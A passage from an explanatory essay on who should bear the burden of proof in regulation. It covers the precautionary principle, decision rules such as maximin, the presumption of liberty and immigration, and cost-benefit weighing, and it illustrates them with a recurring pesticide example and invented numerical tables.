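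Requiring the study can also keep good products off the market. If the pesticide were for a minor crop and would earn only 2 million, then by the same arithmetic the maker would expect to lose 0.2 million if it did the study. The product would never reach farmers, even if it were harmless and much better than the older one. Partly for this reason, laws that put the burden on producers often include exemptions for minor or experimental uses.

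A government might also get the information without moving the whole burden, by requiring every maker to run a standard set of tests but still licensing the product unless critics proved it dangerous. Sachs points out that the American agency had the power to order tests, but it needed substantial evidence of risk before using it, and each order took two to ten years. That is a good objection to ordering tests case by case, but not to requiring them of every maker. So the argument from information mainly supports giving the maker the burden of production, the duty to supply evidence. It gives less support for making the maker lose when the evidence is in but still inconclusive.

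Sachs accepts that research often leaves such doubts. For example, even extensive testing may not resolve the effects of very low doses, and the government then needs a default. An incentive to run tests also doesn't give a maker a reason to run them well, since a maker that pays for its own studies still hopes they will find no harm.

### Outcomes that nobody could undo

The German philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristic of fear", which gives pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. John Harris and Søren Holm object that people who systematically discount evidence on one side will end up with distorted beliefs. Defenders can reply that the heuristic is meant to guide regulators' decisions, not scientists' beliefs. It is still hard to use because someone can nearly always produce a gloomier forecast.

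Decision theorists have a more precise rule for avoiding the worst, called maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It leads to poor choices in many ordinary cases. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because 6 is more than 5. But if the better result has a 99 percent chance in each case, the first option yields about 7 on average and the second about 15.

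In a 2006 paper, Stephen Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions drawn from the political philosopher John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions.

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities of the outcomes with any confidence.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
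4. Those outcomes are realistic threats and not mere fantasies.

Gardiner thinks that buying insurance meets these conditions, and that the dispute over climate change is mostly about whether they hold. The pesticide case fails the second condition. If the government refuses the licence, the guaranteed minimum is an outcome in which farmworkers are sick, and they care a great deal about doing better than that.

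Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. When they hold, many rules give the same answer, so their agreement offers little guidance once the conditions are relaxed. Hansson's example of a dying lake shows that cautious rules can then disagree. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, or the lake might recover or die regardless. The treatment would do some harm to land animals that drink the water (−5), but the death of the lake would be worse (−12).

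| | Treatment would save the lake | Lake recovers regardless | Lake dies regardless | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Under maximin, the regulator should do nothing, because the worst result is then −12 rather than −17. Under another rule, minimax regret, the regulator should add the iron acetate. This rule compares each result with the best one achievable in the same circumstances and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Each rule has defenders who consider it the right expression of precaution, so a regulator who decides to be cautious must still choose between them.

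Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and three co-authors gave an uncompromising version of the argument in a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle and genetically modified crops. They restrict the principle to risks of ruin, meaning irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system. If each exposure to a risk has probability p of causing ruin, the chance of surviving n exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With a one-in-a-thousand risk, the chance of surviving a thousand exposures is about 37 percent. They argue that comparing average costs and benefits is misleading here, because no later gains can make up for ruin. They conclude that proponents must show safety to near certainty, and apply this to genetically modified crops because the crops reproduce and could affect ecosystems everywhere.

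Plant scientists have replied that breeders have long altered crops by crossing them and by treating seeds with radiation and chemicals, which usually changes more genes, and less predictably, than genetic engineering does. In 2016, a review by the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the engineered crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventionally bred ones. Taleb and his co-authors can answer that years without a disaster are weak evidence about rare ones. But their formula leads to ruin only if the true probability of disaster is above zero and does not fall quickly as people learn, and the two sides dispute whether it meets those conditions. Being unable to rule out a disaster is not enough to make their case, because nobody can rule out a catastrophic plant disease that an engineered crop would have prevented either.

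The argument doesn't extend to most regulatory disputes. Serious damage to one country's rivers, for example, would not be ruin in Taleb's sense.

### Whether anyone can prove safety

Harris and Holm also object that the risk-creator rule is too demanding and would halt progress. The science writer Ronald Bailey parodied it as a "Federal Leaping Commission", which would let people leap only after they had proved that no living thing would ever be hurt. Defenders of the rule usually reply that risk-creators have to show safety only up to a threshold.

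This is a good reply on behalf of Sachs, but some advocates did ask for more, so the critics were not simply inventing the view they attacked. The Sierra Club's *Precautionary Principle* (2001), the policy of a large American environmental group, places the burden of proof "as to the harmlessness of the activity" on the proponent. Applegate, in *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, describes the core of the principle as restricting uncertain but potentially serious activities until the uncertainty is largely resolved. Sachs regards the most extreme formulations as outliers, but SEHN, which convened the Wingspread meeting, said in announcing the Wingspread statement that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness".

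The maker's task is possible if the law sets a threshold. Legislators could require the maker to show that there is no substantial risk to health, that the benefits outweigh the risks, or that the product meets safety standards. Suppose the maker surveys 300 streams beside treated fields and finds serious damage in none of them. If such damage happened in 1 percent of these streams, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of finding none in the survey. The maker therefore has good evidence that the rate is below 1 percent, though not proof that damage never happens.

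A two-year survey would miss harm that takes ten years to build up. To address such harm, the maker would have to wait ten years, begin with a few districts, or argue from what chemists know about similar products. So the objection still applies, but only to slow harms, for which a reasonable threshold can take too long to meet.

Critics also list inventions that the rule might have stopped, including electricity, plastics, antibiotics and the internet. Sachs answers that drug companies have kept developing antibiotics since the 1940s under a licensing system that puts the burden of proof on them. However, as Sachs mentions in a footnote, before 1962 a new drug application counted as approved unless the government objected. The early antibiotics therefore reached patients under a weaker rule than the one Sachs defends.

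### Showing a credible threat first

If a maker must answer every suspicion about a product, opponents can block it by raising new ones. Some defenders of the rule therefore divide the burden. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arcuri proposes that people who want to regulate an activity should offer at least some evidence that it might cause serious or irreversible harm, while the activity's proponents should have to supply certain information to get approval. Sachs similarly exempts activities with no credible evidence of risk.

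It matters how much the challenger has to show. David Resnik, another defender of precaution, argues that a threat can be plausible even when no one can say that it is probable. Scientists can judge plausibility by asking whether a suspected harm fits with what they already know and whether there are precedents for it. The European Environment Agency also discusses using different strengths of evidence for different purposes. The pesticide's critics can cite both their stream study and the harm to wildlife from DDT, which persisted and accumulated in the same way. That seems enough to require an answer from the maker, though not enough to prove that the pesticide causes harm.

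A two-stage rule lets some products go on sale that would fail an examination. Suppose critics must show at least a 10 percent chance of serious damage before the burden passes to the maker, who must then bring the estimate down to 5 percent. A product with an 8 percent chance of serious damage would go on sale unexamined. The government accepts this so that it doesn't have to examine every product.

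A more serious problem is that makers again have an incentive not to do research, since without it critics may have no evidence with which to start the process. One solution is to base the first stage on properties that a laboratory can measure before anyone is harmed. The European Union's chemicals law does this when it singles out substances partly because they cause cancer or accumulate in living things. Under such a rule, the new pesticide's persistence would be enough to place the burden on its maker, and the critics wouldn't need the stream study.

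### Risks on every side

The best-known objection to the rule comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He argues in *Paralyzing Principle* that "risks are on all sides of social situations", so a consistently precautionary government could neither act nor do nothing. The choice about the pesticide has risks on both sides, and so does the choice to test new drugs strictly, since strict testing keeps out dangerous drugs but also delays ones that would save lives. Sunstein thinks the rule seems to give guidance only because people tend to notice new risks that have been in the news and overlook the risks of carrying on as before.

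Sachs replies that Sunstein attacks an extreme version of the principle, which requires regulating any possible risk even on speculative evidence. Limiting the rule to serious threats removes many of the conflicts, but not those where both options pose a serious threat, as they do for the pesticide. Sachs also points to medical licensing. Licensing reduces the supply of doctors, which can lead to deaths in places that have too few, yet nobody finds it impossible to say whether it is the cautious policy. That is true, but probably because most people have compared the two risks and think untrained surgeons are worse. Their confidence may come more from that comparison than from the principle.

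Another reply is that legislators can write the trade-off into the law. The treaty that banned DDT worldwide in 2001 allowed countries to register to keep using it against malarial mosquitoes. The European chemicals law lets a manufacturer keep selling a hazardous substance if it shows, among other things, that the benefits to society outweigh the risks. These laws are workable, but they move the risk-creator rule closer to the weighing view, since the manufacturer has to show that the benefits are greater. The rule then mostly determines who does the weighing and who loses if the result is unclear.

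Steel tries to answer Sunstein while keeping precaution as a guide to the decision itself. In Steel's account, any version of the precautionary principle has three parts: a kind of harm, a level of knowledge, and a precaution to take when both conditions are met. Two tests, which Steel together calls proportionality, limit the precautions a version can justify. The consistency test rules out a precaution if the same version would also recommend against it. The efficiency test favors the less costly of the remaining precautions.

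Suppose the government defines serious harm as widespread illness or lasting damage to a whole river system, and acts whenever there is a scientifically plausible way for such harm to occur. With invented costs, the tests work out as follows.

| Precaution | Serious harm it plausibly allows | Consistent? | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the new pesticide and change nothing else | Farmworkers go on falling ill | No | None |
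| License the new pesticide and withdraw the older one | Lasting damage to rivers | No | 1 million |
| Refuse the new pesticide and require protective equipment for the older one | None, if the equipment works | Yes | 4 million |
| Withdraw both and accept smaller harvests | None | Yes | 40 million |

Both options under debate fail the consistency test. Two others pass, and the efficiency test selects the protective equipment, which neither side had proposed.

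Suppose the equipment is too hot to wear in summer and smaller harvests would leave people hungry, so no option passes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel's procedure is to fix the safety target and then use the least demanding level of knowledge that gives consistent results. The government would therefore have to require more than a plausible mechanism. If it counts only harms that repeated studies have confirmed, the farmworkers' illness qualifies but the damage to rivers does not. The principle then recommends withdrawing the older pesticide and licensing the new one. This seems right if the alternative is a serious harm that is certain to continue, though some people will find it strange that a precautionary rule can favour the less tested product.

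Steel's tests answer the charge that the principle must contradict itself, but much depends on which harms the government counts as serious. If it had counted only lasting environmental damage, simply refusing the new pesticide would have passed the tests. Reviewing Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Neil Manson objects that Steel never explains what makes a harm catastrophic, or how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. Manson also worries about counting the same harm two or three times. Cautious scientists might report a 30 percent risk where others would have reported 15 percent, and regulators might then apply a strict threshold to the higher figure.

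*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* discusses another difficulty, which comes from using thresholds. Suppose the rule prohibits anything with more than a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and ten chemicals each have an independent 0.5 percent chance. The rule allows each chemical alone but prohibits all ten together, because their combined chance is almost 5 percent. So the regulator can't apply the rule safely to one chemical without knowing about the others, including those that companies haven't invented yet.

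Steel has since worked on a different formulation, which ranks options by how well they avoid catastrophe and uses ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023) applies it to choices between several possible catastrophes. Its answers are clear but can be extreme. If the loss of a river system counts as a catastrophe and illness among farmworkers does not, then lowering the risk to the rivers from 30 percent to 29.9 percent would justify any number of sick farmworkers.

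A less formal answer to Sunstein comes from the history of regulation. Steel argues that governments have often responded to serious environmental problems only after long and damaging delays, while harmful overreactions have been rare. The usual examples of delay include asbestos and tobacco. One supposed case of excessive precaution was only a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. On this argument, placing the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk corrects for a known bias toward delay, which arises because delay often suits an influential party in the short term while the harm is distant or uncertain.

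That is a reason to favour the rule, though the historical record has gaps. We can count the victims of asbestos, but not the people who would have benefited from a product that no company developed because of the cost of proving it safe. Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*, adds that Steel's history concerns catastrophes in health and environmental policy, whereas Steel applies the principle more widely, including to preventive war and riding a motorcycle without a helmet.

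### Who counts as creating a risk

Some defenders of precaution answer Sunstein by saying that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. If so, the government should worry more about licensing a harmful pesticide than about failing to license a good one. Steel rejects this reply because regulating is itself a government action. If the government bans a safer pesticide, farmworkers who would have switched to it might reasonably say that the government is partly responsible for their illness. The maker of the older pesticide still creates the risk, but the ban has taken away a way to avoid it.

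Some risks have no creator. Sachs lists natural disasters, contagious diseases and old waste sites as cases with no proponent to bear the burden of proof. Climate change doesn't fit well either. The lack of a creator matters most when a competing risk does have one. If a health ministry proposes to spray insecticide against malaria, it would have to justify the risk from the insecticide, but nobody would have to justify the risk of malaria from not spraying.

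Sachs therefore limits the rule to serious risks that people have not accepted and that lawsuits or later regulation would handle badly. Sachs would not apply it to chainsaws or skydiving, because the people at risk mostly know the danger and the courts deal reasonably well with the injuries.

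## The case that whoever restricts freedom must justify it

Under the presumption of liberty, people may do as they choose until someone gives good grounds for stopping them. Skydivers and chainsaw owners therefore don't have to justify what they do, and don't need Sachs's exemption. The same applies to a company that wants to sell a pesticide to willing farmers.

Whately thought a reformer could cancel his presumption for the status quo by showing that the existing rule restricts freedom. If opponents demand reasons for removing a restriction, the reformer may reply that "every Restriction is in itself an evil", so its defenders must show that it prevents some greater evil. The reformer need not name any particular inconvenience it causes, because the fact that it is unnecessary is reason enough to abolish it. Defenders of an existing ban on all unlicensed pesticides, for example, would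 have to justify keeping it.

This reply is as weak as Whately's case for existing institutions. A restriction may be only a very small evil in itself, in which case any slightly larger benefit justifies it. Anyone who asks more of its defenders needs a reason to think that restrictions are usually worse than they look, or that freedom deserves extra weight.

### Why freedom might deserve extra weight

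In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill argued that in practical matters the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to prohibit something or to give one group privileges over another, just as it falls on the accuser in a murder trial. The laws that put wives under their husbands' authority did both, so Mill thought there was a "double presumption" against them and that they should fall unless their defenders could remove all doubt. He expected people instead to ask him to refute every argument for the custom and then to prove a negative, because they took its universality as evidence in its favour.

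Mill accepted that if people had tried several ways of organising society and settled on one because it worked best, its survival would be some evidence for it. But nobody had ever tried equality between the sexes, and he traced the existing arrangement to men's greater physical strength. Mill's rule deals with unjust institutions better than a presumption in favour of the status quo does, because the slaveholder bears the burden from the start and nobody has to prove that abolition will leave the colony prosperous.

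Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly", because people care most about their own lives and know their own circumstances best. Mill trusted the public's judgment more on conduct that affects others, because there the majority only has to judge its own interests. The argument is therefore a much stronger objection to banning skydiving than to regulating a company whose product gets into other people's rivers.

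In *Harm to Self*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg (1986) defended the liberal view that only harm to others and serious offence to others can count in favour of making something a crime. He defined harm narrowly, as a setback to someone's interests that violates their rights. A farmworker made ill by a dangerous pesticide they freely agreed to handle has suffered a setback but no harm in this sense, whereas a family downstream that never agreed to the risk may well have been wronged.

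In the earlier *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg discusses how much evidence of harm the American Civil Liberties Union required before accepting censorship of obscene books and films. The organisation opposed censorship unless the material created a clear and present danger of serious harm, and studies of its effects had been inconclusive. It set this high standard because mistaken censorship would suppress valuable work along with the worthless and make writers with unusual ideas more cautious. Wrongly allowing a pesticide leaves farmworkers ill, which may be worse, and it isn't obvious that wrongly banning one does the kind of harm that censorship does, since it doesn't make anyone afraid to speak.

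The political philosopher Gerald Gaus named the general position the Fundamental Liberal Principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996) explains that freedom is morally basic, so anyone who would limit it, especially by force, has to justify doing so. Even the existence of a government needs a justification. But accepting the principle doesn't commit anyone to a small government. Thomas Hobbes accepted it but argued that people had good reason to accept drastic limits on their freedom.

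### An argument from logic alone

Another defence is meant to work without assuming that freedom is valuable. *Liberty, Presumption of*, an entry in an online libertarian encyclopedia, argues that the possible objections to any act are endless. However many a person refutes, another may remain, so nobody could ever prove that there is no sufficient reason against an act. A challenger has to establish only one such reason. The entry concludes that the burden belongs to the challenger, since nobody else can meet it.

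This is a good argument against demanding that people prove their conduct harmless in every respect. It is much weaker once the law sets a threshold of harm, because a pesticide maker can use a survey of streams to show that serious damage is rare. The argument also applies to any act, including an act of government. A minister who wants to ban the pesticide cannot refute every conceivable objection to the ban either, while the maker needs only one good objection. By the same logic, the minister could go ahead until somebody proved the ban mistaken. To avoid this, a libertarian must explain why private acts deserve a protection that official acts do not, and that explanation will surely appeal to the value of freedom after all.

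### Whether every freedom counts

Mill is usually cited for a general presumption of liberty, but Powers, Faden and Saghai (2012) argue in *Liberty, Mill, and the Framework of Public Health Ethics* that he never held one. On their reading, he sorted freedoms into three groups. Some, such as freedom of conscience, are immune from interference. Others have a presumption in their favor, which other people's interests can outweigh. Most commercial freedoms have neither protection, because they have little to do with directing one's own life, which Mill mainly wanted to protect.

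Their best evidence is the last chapter of *On Liberty*, where Mill calls trade "a social act" and defends free trade on grounds other than individual liberty. He thought governments should usually leave producers alone because controls on them tend not to work. In his view, rules against adulterated goods and rules protecting workers in dangerous jobs raised few questions of liberty. On this reading, the pesticide's maker has no special claim to be left alone, and the government can simply ask whether a restriction would do more good than harm.

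But the same passage also says that "all restraint, quâ restraint, is an evil" and that, other things being equal, leaving people to themselves is better than controlling them. That sounds like Whately's thin presumption, which would do little more than break a tie in the maker's favour. Mill also objected to some restrictions for buyers' sake, including some on the sale of poisons. He accepted a register of purchases and warning labels, since no buyer could wish not to know that a product is poisonous. But he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate in every case, because it would make poison expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. He was worried there about people using poison on themselves or on a victim, not about poison that drifts downstream.

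Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2018) raises a similar doubt about actual societies. Some protect particular liberties with very strong presumptions, but none treats liberty in general as the default. American tax authorities, for example, routinely seize property and leave the owner to prove that no tax was due.

The libertarian encyclopedia replies that covering trivial freedoms is no more a flaw in the presumption than keeping ordinary people dry along with great ones is a flaw in an umbrella. Ranking freedoms would also give somebody the power to decide which ones matter, and that danger is real for speech and religion. But a presumption strong enough to protect religion would make ordinary product regulation almost impossible, and weakening it to allow that regulation would leave religion poorly protected, so courts that care about both will have to rank freedoms somehow.

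### New technology

The philosopher Max More applied this presumption to technology in 2004, when he proposed the "proactionary principle" as a rival to the precautionary principle. It treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable to humanity, and a later version explicitly places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. Under the principle, regulators should weigh the harm a restriction does and the opportunities it closes off, treat natural risks on the same basis as technological ones, and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones.

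Someone who thinks that no side bears a general burden could also accept most of these requirements, since they only oblige regulators to count everything. More argues that the burden should also fall on restrictors because people tend to overlook the benefits of things that don't exist yet. O'Hara claims the reverse, that people undervalue what they already have. Both biases are plausible, and neither writer has shown that one is generally larger.

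In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. Otherwise, he thinks society should deal with problems as they arise, through lawsuits, education and changing social norms. His main example is the internet, which the US government largely left to private companies in the 1990s. A licensing board in 1995 could hardly have judged search engines or online encyclopedias in advance, and might have refused them because of harms that users later learned to manage.

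The internet is a favourable example for this argument because companies can change software in days, and many early problems fell on people who had chosen to go online. The new pesticide has neither feature. By the time a lawsuit established the damage to rivers, the pesticide already released would continue to act for years. Thierer accepts precaution where harm would be highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. The pesticide's harm might be irreversible without being highly probable, so whether his exception covers it depends on whether one of those features is enough.

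### Immigration

Critics of regulating a new product can often appeal to both freedom and established practice, but in disputes about immigration the two support opposite sides. Most rich countries have restricted immigration for about a century, so a presumption for the status quo puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to admit many more people. A presumption of liberty instead requires the government to justify each refusal.

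In *Is There a Right to Immigrate?* (2010), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that whoever restricts freedom must justify it. In his example, a hungry man, Marvin, walks to a market to buy bread from sellers who would gladly serve him. Sam blocks the road by force, and Marvin goes home and starves. Sam has harmed Marvin by coercion, rather than merely failing to help him, so he needs a very good justification. Huemer thinks a government does the same when it turns away a poor migrant whom employers and landlords are ready to accept.

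Huemer then applies the example to common arguments for restricting immigration. Suppose Sam's daughter is shopping at the market, and Marvin's custom would push up the price of bread a little. Huemer argues that this wouldn't justify Sam in stopping Marvin by force, so governments can't exclude migrants merely because they would compete with native workers for jobs. He adds that if migrants would cost the public too much, a government could tax them more or limit their benefits, which would harm them less than exclusion.

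The comparison is strongest for people in desperate poverty. Someone who already earns a fair living and wants a higher wage loses much less by being excluded, so a government would need less justification for excluding them. Opponents also deny that a country is like a public market. Sam's actions would be easier to justify if he owned the road, and the dispute is partly about whether citizens collectively own their country.

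In *Economics and Emigration* (2011), the economist Michael Clemens surveyed model estimates of the gains from removing all barriers to migration. They were typically 50 to 150 percent of world output, or roughly 35 to 105 trillion dollars a year when annual output was about 70 trillion. Estimates of the gains from removing all remaining barriers to trade or capital flows were a few percent at most. Clemens calculated that the world would gain more if just one in twenty people left the poor regions than if all barriers to trade and capital flows were removed.

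These gains arise because the same person usually produces far more in a rich country than in a poor one. The models must assume that this difference comes mostly from the place, including its institutions, infrastructure and firms, and that it would persist after very large numbers of people arrived. The gains shrink if migrants bring low productivity with them, for instance through habits of work or politics that weaken the institutions they join. Nobody has observed migration on the scale assumed in the larger estimates, so the models extrapolate far beyond the evidence.

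Clemens and Lant Pritchett examined this worry in *The New Economic Case for Migration Restrictions* (2016). Their model has three main parts. Transmission is how much of their home country's productivity migrants bring with them. Assimilation is how far they come to resemble natives over time. Congestion is how much these two change as the number of migrants rises.

A made-up example, much simpler than their model, shows why congestion matters. Suppose a worker produces 50 in a rich country and 10 in a poor one. A migrant who fully adopts the rich country's productivity adds 40 to world output, and one who keeps all of the old productivity adds nothing. Suppose also that the share of their old productivity that migrants keep rises by a tenth for each extra migrant per ten native workers.

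| Migrants per ten native workers | Share of the productivity gap that migrants bring | Gain in world output | Average output per worker in the rich country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 36 | 49.6 |
| 3 | 30 percent | 84 | 47.2 |
| 5 | 50 percent | 100 | 43.3 |
| 7 | 70 percent | 84 | 38.5 |
| 10 | 100 percent | 0 | 30.0 |

The best policy for world output lies between a closed border and an open one. Without congestion, each additional migrant would add to the gain as long as migrants left behind any of their home country's low productivity. With congestion, the case for restriction depends on where a country stands in the table. Clemens and Pritchett concluded, on the evidence they had, that efficient policy would keep some restrictions but loosen current ones. So the concern about productivity, even if correct, does not justify current policy on grounds of world output.

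It may justify more on behalf of natives. If everyone in the rich country earned the average in the last column, natives would earn about 13 percent less at the point where the world gains most, and migrants would earn more than four times what they did at home. A defender of restriction can argue that a government owes more to its own citizens. Huemer would reply that Sam may not block the road even if he owes more to his daughter.

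The two presumptions differ less on how to make a change. Huemer suggests raising immigration by a million people a year until everyone who wants to come has come or serious harm appears. O'Hara and Oakeshott would approve of the pace, although people who have settled can't simply be sent back if the experiment goes badly. But if the evidence were unclear after ten years, Huemer would continue the increases, while a defender of the status quo could stop them.

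### Risks to other people

The presumption of liberty is weakest where one person's conduct endangers others. In *On Liberty*, Mill holds that once conduct damages other people's interests, whether interference would promote the general welfare becomes open to discussion. He adds that a "definite risk of damage" is enough to take a case out of the province of liberty, but "merely contingent" harm is not. Feinberg, in *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, similarly counts unreasonable risk to others, as well as actual harm, as a reason for prohibition.

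Mill doesn't say how definite the risk must be, and that is usually what people in a scientific controversy disagree about. In the pesticide case, advisers put the probability of serious damage to rivers at 30 percent. If "definite" means proven, the pesticide stays within the province of liberty and its critics lose. If any real probability is enough, the presumption no longer applies and the government compares costs and benefits. Mill's wording elsewhere, "damage, or probability of damage", favours the second reading. Philosophers have since made the matter harder to state. Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, finds many different harm principles in the literature, and many objections that work against only some of them.

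Defenders of the presumption can answer that it requires only that critics show a credible threat before anyone restricts a product. That is sensible, but some defenders of the risk-creator rule require the same. The two sides then disagree only about which side should lose when there is a credible threat but the evidence remains unclear.

Harms that build up from many small contributions raise a different difficulty. Suppose a river can absorb the runoff from 500 farms, and 1,000 farmers want to spray. Each farmer's runoff makes no noticeable difference, so no individual restriction seems justified, yet together they ruin the river. Feinberg added practical rules for such cases that neither permit nor prohibit everyone. The government might, for instance, issue 500 permits or halve the amount each farmer may use. The restriction on each farmer is then justified only by what all the others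 are doing. Feinberg admitted that with such additions the harm principle loses its simplicity and its neutrality between values.

Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, raises a deeper objection. Almost everything people do, including driving to work, puts somebody at some risk, so a rule against imposing any risk would forbid almost all action. Fried describes an "irreducible conflict between freedom of action and freedom from expected harm", which can be regulated only by accepting that small benefits to many people can justify a risk of serious harm to one. If so, a presumption in favor of freedom can't replace comparing the two sides, because there is a freedom on each side.

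### When both sides claim freedom

If a pesticide kills the fish in a river, a family that has fished there for years may no longer be able to. Banning the pesticide restricts farmers, but allowing it restricts the family, so Whately's premise that every restriction is an evil applies to both choices.

Some liberals would answer that only the ban restricts freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Isaiah Berlin, who held that people lack political liberty only when other human beings prevent them from doing something, and that coercion means deliberate interference. The farmers don't intend to stop anyone fishing. But the British socialist R. H. Tawney held that freedom is the effective power to pursue one's ends, and on that view the family has clearly lost some. People who disagree about what freedom is will disagree about who has the burden of proof, and neither side can use the presumption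 to persuade the other.

A stronger reply appeals to rights. If the family has a right to clean water, the farmers are interfering with it and must justify spraying, but if the farmers have a right to spray, the family must justify stopping them. This makes the presumption usable again, but only once the rights are settled, and in disputes over new technology they often are not.

Immigration raises the same problem. The philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman argued in 2008 that freedom of association includes the freedom not to associate. He reasoned that just as people may refuse a marriage proposal and a club may turn away an applicant, citizens may decline to admit newcomers. If that is right, opening the border also limits a freedom. The usual reply is that a closed border restricts citizens too, such as an employer who wants to hire a foreigner or a woman who wants her brother to live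 nearby. A club's refusal is different because its members can still invite the applicant to dinner.

One could follow John Rawls's first principle of justice, which grants each person the most extensive system of basic liberties compatible with the same system for everyone else. The principle would rule out a freedom that only farmers enjoyed at other people's expense, but someone would still have to decide whether spraying and fishing are basic liberties.

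## The case against any general burden: weighing costs and benefits

In the dispute between farmers who want to spray and a family that wants to fish, each side can call the other's demand a restriction, and either outcome hurts somebody. Advocates of weighing costs and benefits therefore reject a general burden of proof and choose the option with the best expected result.

The case against a general burden of proof comes partly from philosophers who doubt that honest inquirers should demand more of one side than of the other. The rest comes from decision theory, which can be used to work out how strong the evidence must be before acting makes sense.

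### Practices that aim at truth

Dare and Kingsbury think that uneven burdens of proof rarely suit a search for truth. Their clearest example of a legitimate one is formal debate. The Auckland Debating Association tells its judges that an argument stands, however weak, until the other team rebuts it, and that judges can't penalise an error of fact unless the opponents point it out. These rules would be an absurd way to find out whether the motion was true, but the judges only have to decide which team performed better.

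Trials are a harder case, because lawyers often defend the contest between two sides as a good way to discover the truth. Dare and Kingsbury reply that many great cross-examiners made their names by casting doubt on truthful witnesses. Max Steuer, for instance, destroyed the credibility of a key witness and won an acquittal for the owners of the Triangle Shirtwaist factory, where locked doors had trapped workers in a fire. Nobody seriously doubted the prosecution's account. Dare and Kingsbury don't count this against the law, because they think the law is meant more to protect rights than to discover the truth.

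In science, by contrast, critics of a general burden of proof think rival theories should meet the same standard, so they object to the protection doctors gave the acid theory of ulcers. The organisers of a 1983 meeting of Australian gastroenterologists rejected only eight of 67 submissions, including Barry Marshall's study linking ulcers to bacteria.

Dare and Kingsbury hold newcomers and supporters of an accepted theory to the same standard of proof. Scientists might object that newcomers must have more to prove, since scientists can't return to the laboratory every time somebody challenges an accepted theory. Dare and Kingsbury answer that newcomers have more work left to do because the theory's supporters have already done theirs. On this view, a consensus deserves only as much respect as the evidence behind it.

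The evidence for rejecting a hypothesis can look stronger in hindsight than it was at the time. Historians usually say researchers gave up on a bacterial cause of ulcers because of a large 1950s study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer, who found no bacteria in the stomach. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the earlier literature and found that researchers had already abandoned the idea before Palmer's study appeared, though they may have had other good reasons for doing so.

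Dare and Kingsbury allow exceptions where an uneven burden helps people find the truth. A used-car seller knows far more about the car than the buyer does, but the law commonly leaves the buyer to find its faults, because the buyer has a motive to look and the seller has a motive to keep quiet. With income tax, the burden instead falls on the taxpayer, who has the records. These two principles conflict in the pesticide case, because the maker has the data but its critics have the motive to look.

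The tax rule suggests a solution. If taxpayers prove nothing, the authority's own assessment stands, so they have a reason to produce their records. Refusing a licence similarly gives a maker a reason to run a study. In both cases the burden is only a means of getting information, and elsewhere the buyer's rule might work better.

Another of their examples bears on Steel's claim that a burden of proof can correct for a known bias, such as governments' slowness to respond to environmental harm. In the 1970s many orchestras began to hold auditions behind a screen so that judges could not tell whether the player was a woman. The share of women in the top five American orchestras rose from 5 percent in 1970 to 25 percent in 1990, and the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse credited the screen with a substantial part of the increase. The orchestras removed the source of the bias without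 asking men to play better than women. If a government can do something similar, such as keeping officials with a stake in a product off the panel that reviews it, it has less need to use the burden of proof to correct for bias.

None of this shows that policy disputes should do without burdens, since Dare and Kingsbury accept uneven ones in decisions about safety. With the borrowed ladder, they say, we don't mind being wrong "provided we err in the direction of caution". This works for the ladder because, if the handyman wrongly refuses to climb, the only harm is that some leaves stay in the gutter. Wrongly refusing the pesticide would do more harm.

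### Having evidence and having to produce it

Aijaz and colleagues agree with much of this but think it applies to only one kind of burden. They distinguish an attitudinal burden, the duty to have enough evidence for a position, from a dialectical burden, the duty to provide that evidence in a discussion. Similarly, a foreigner visiting the United States needs a visa for the whole stay but has to show it only occasionally, such as at the airport.

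When people want only to know what is true, those who assert a claim and those who deny it must have an equal duty to have evidence. This is because evidence that raises the probability of the claim by 10 points lowers the probability of its denial by 10 points.

The duty to provide evidence is often uneven because people have limited time. If a stranger says his name is Chris, there is no point in demanding proof. If someone says the Crimean War was faked, they should explain why before anyone tries to refute them. Astronomers who mention in passing that the Earth is slightly flattened at the poles need evidence as good as any challenger would need, but they don't have to present it each time.

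On this account, burdens of this second kind are rules of thumb for efficient discussion that depend on the circumstances. Whoever spreads an outrageous rumour should normally defend it, but because people are quick to believe sensational stories, it may be better for someone to rebut it at once. If a rumour spread that the new pesticide caused birth defects, its maker would be wise to publish what it knew, even if the people spreading the rumour had offered no evidence.

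The distinction is useful in policy disputes because people confuse the two burdens. Scientists who hold the mainstream view may fairly ask a challenger to speak first, but whether their view wins if the evidence is inconclusive depends on who bears the burden of persuasion.

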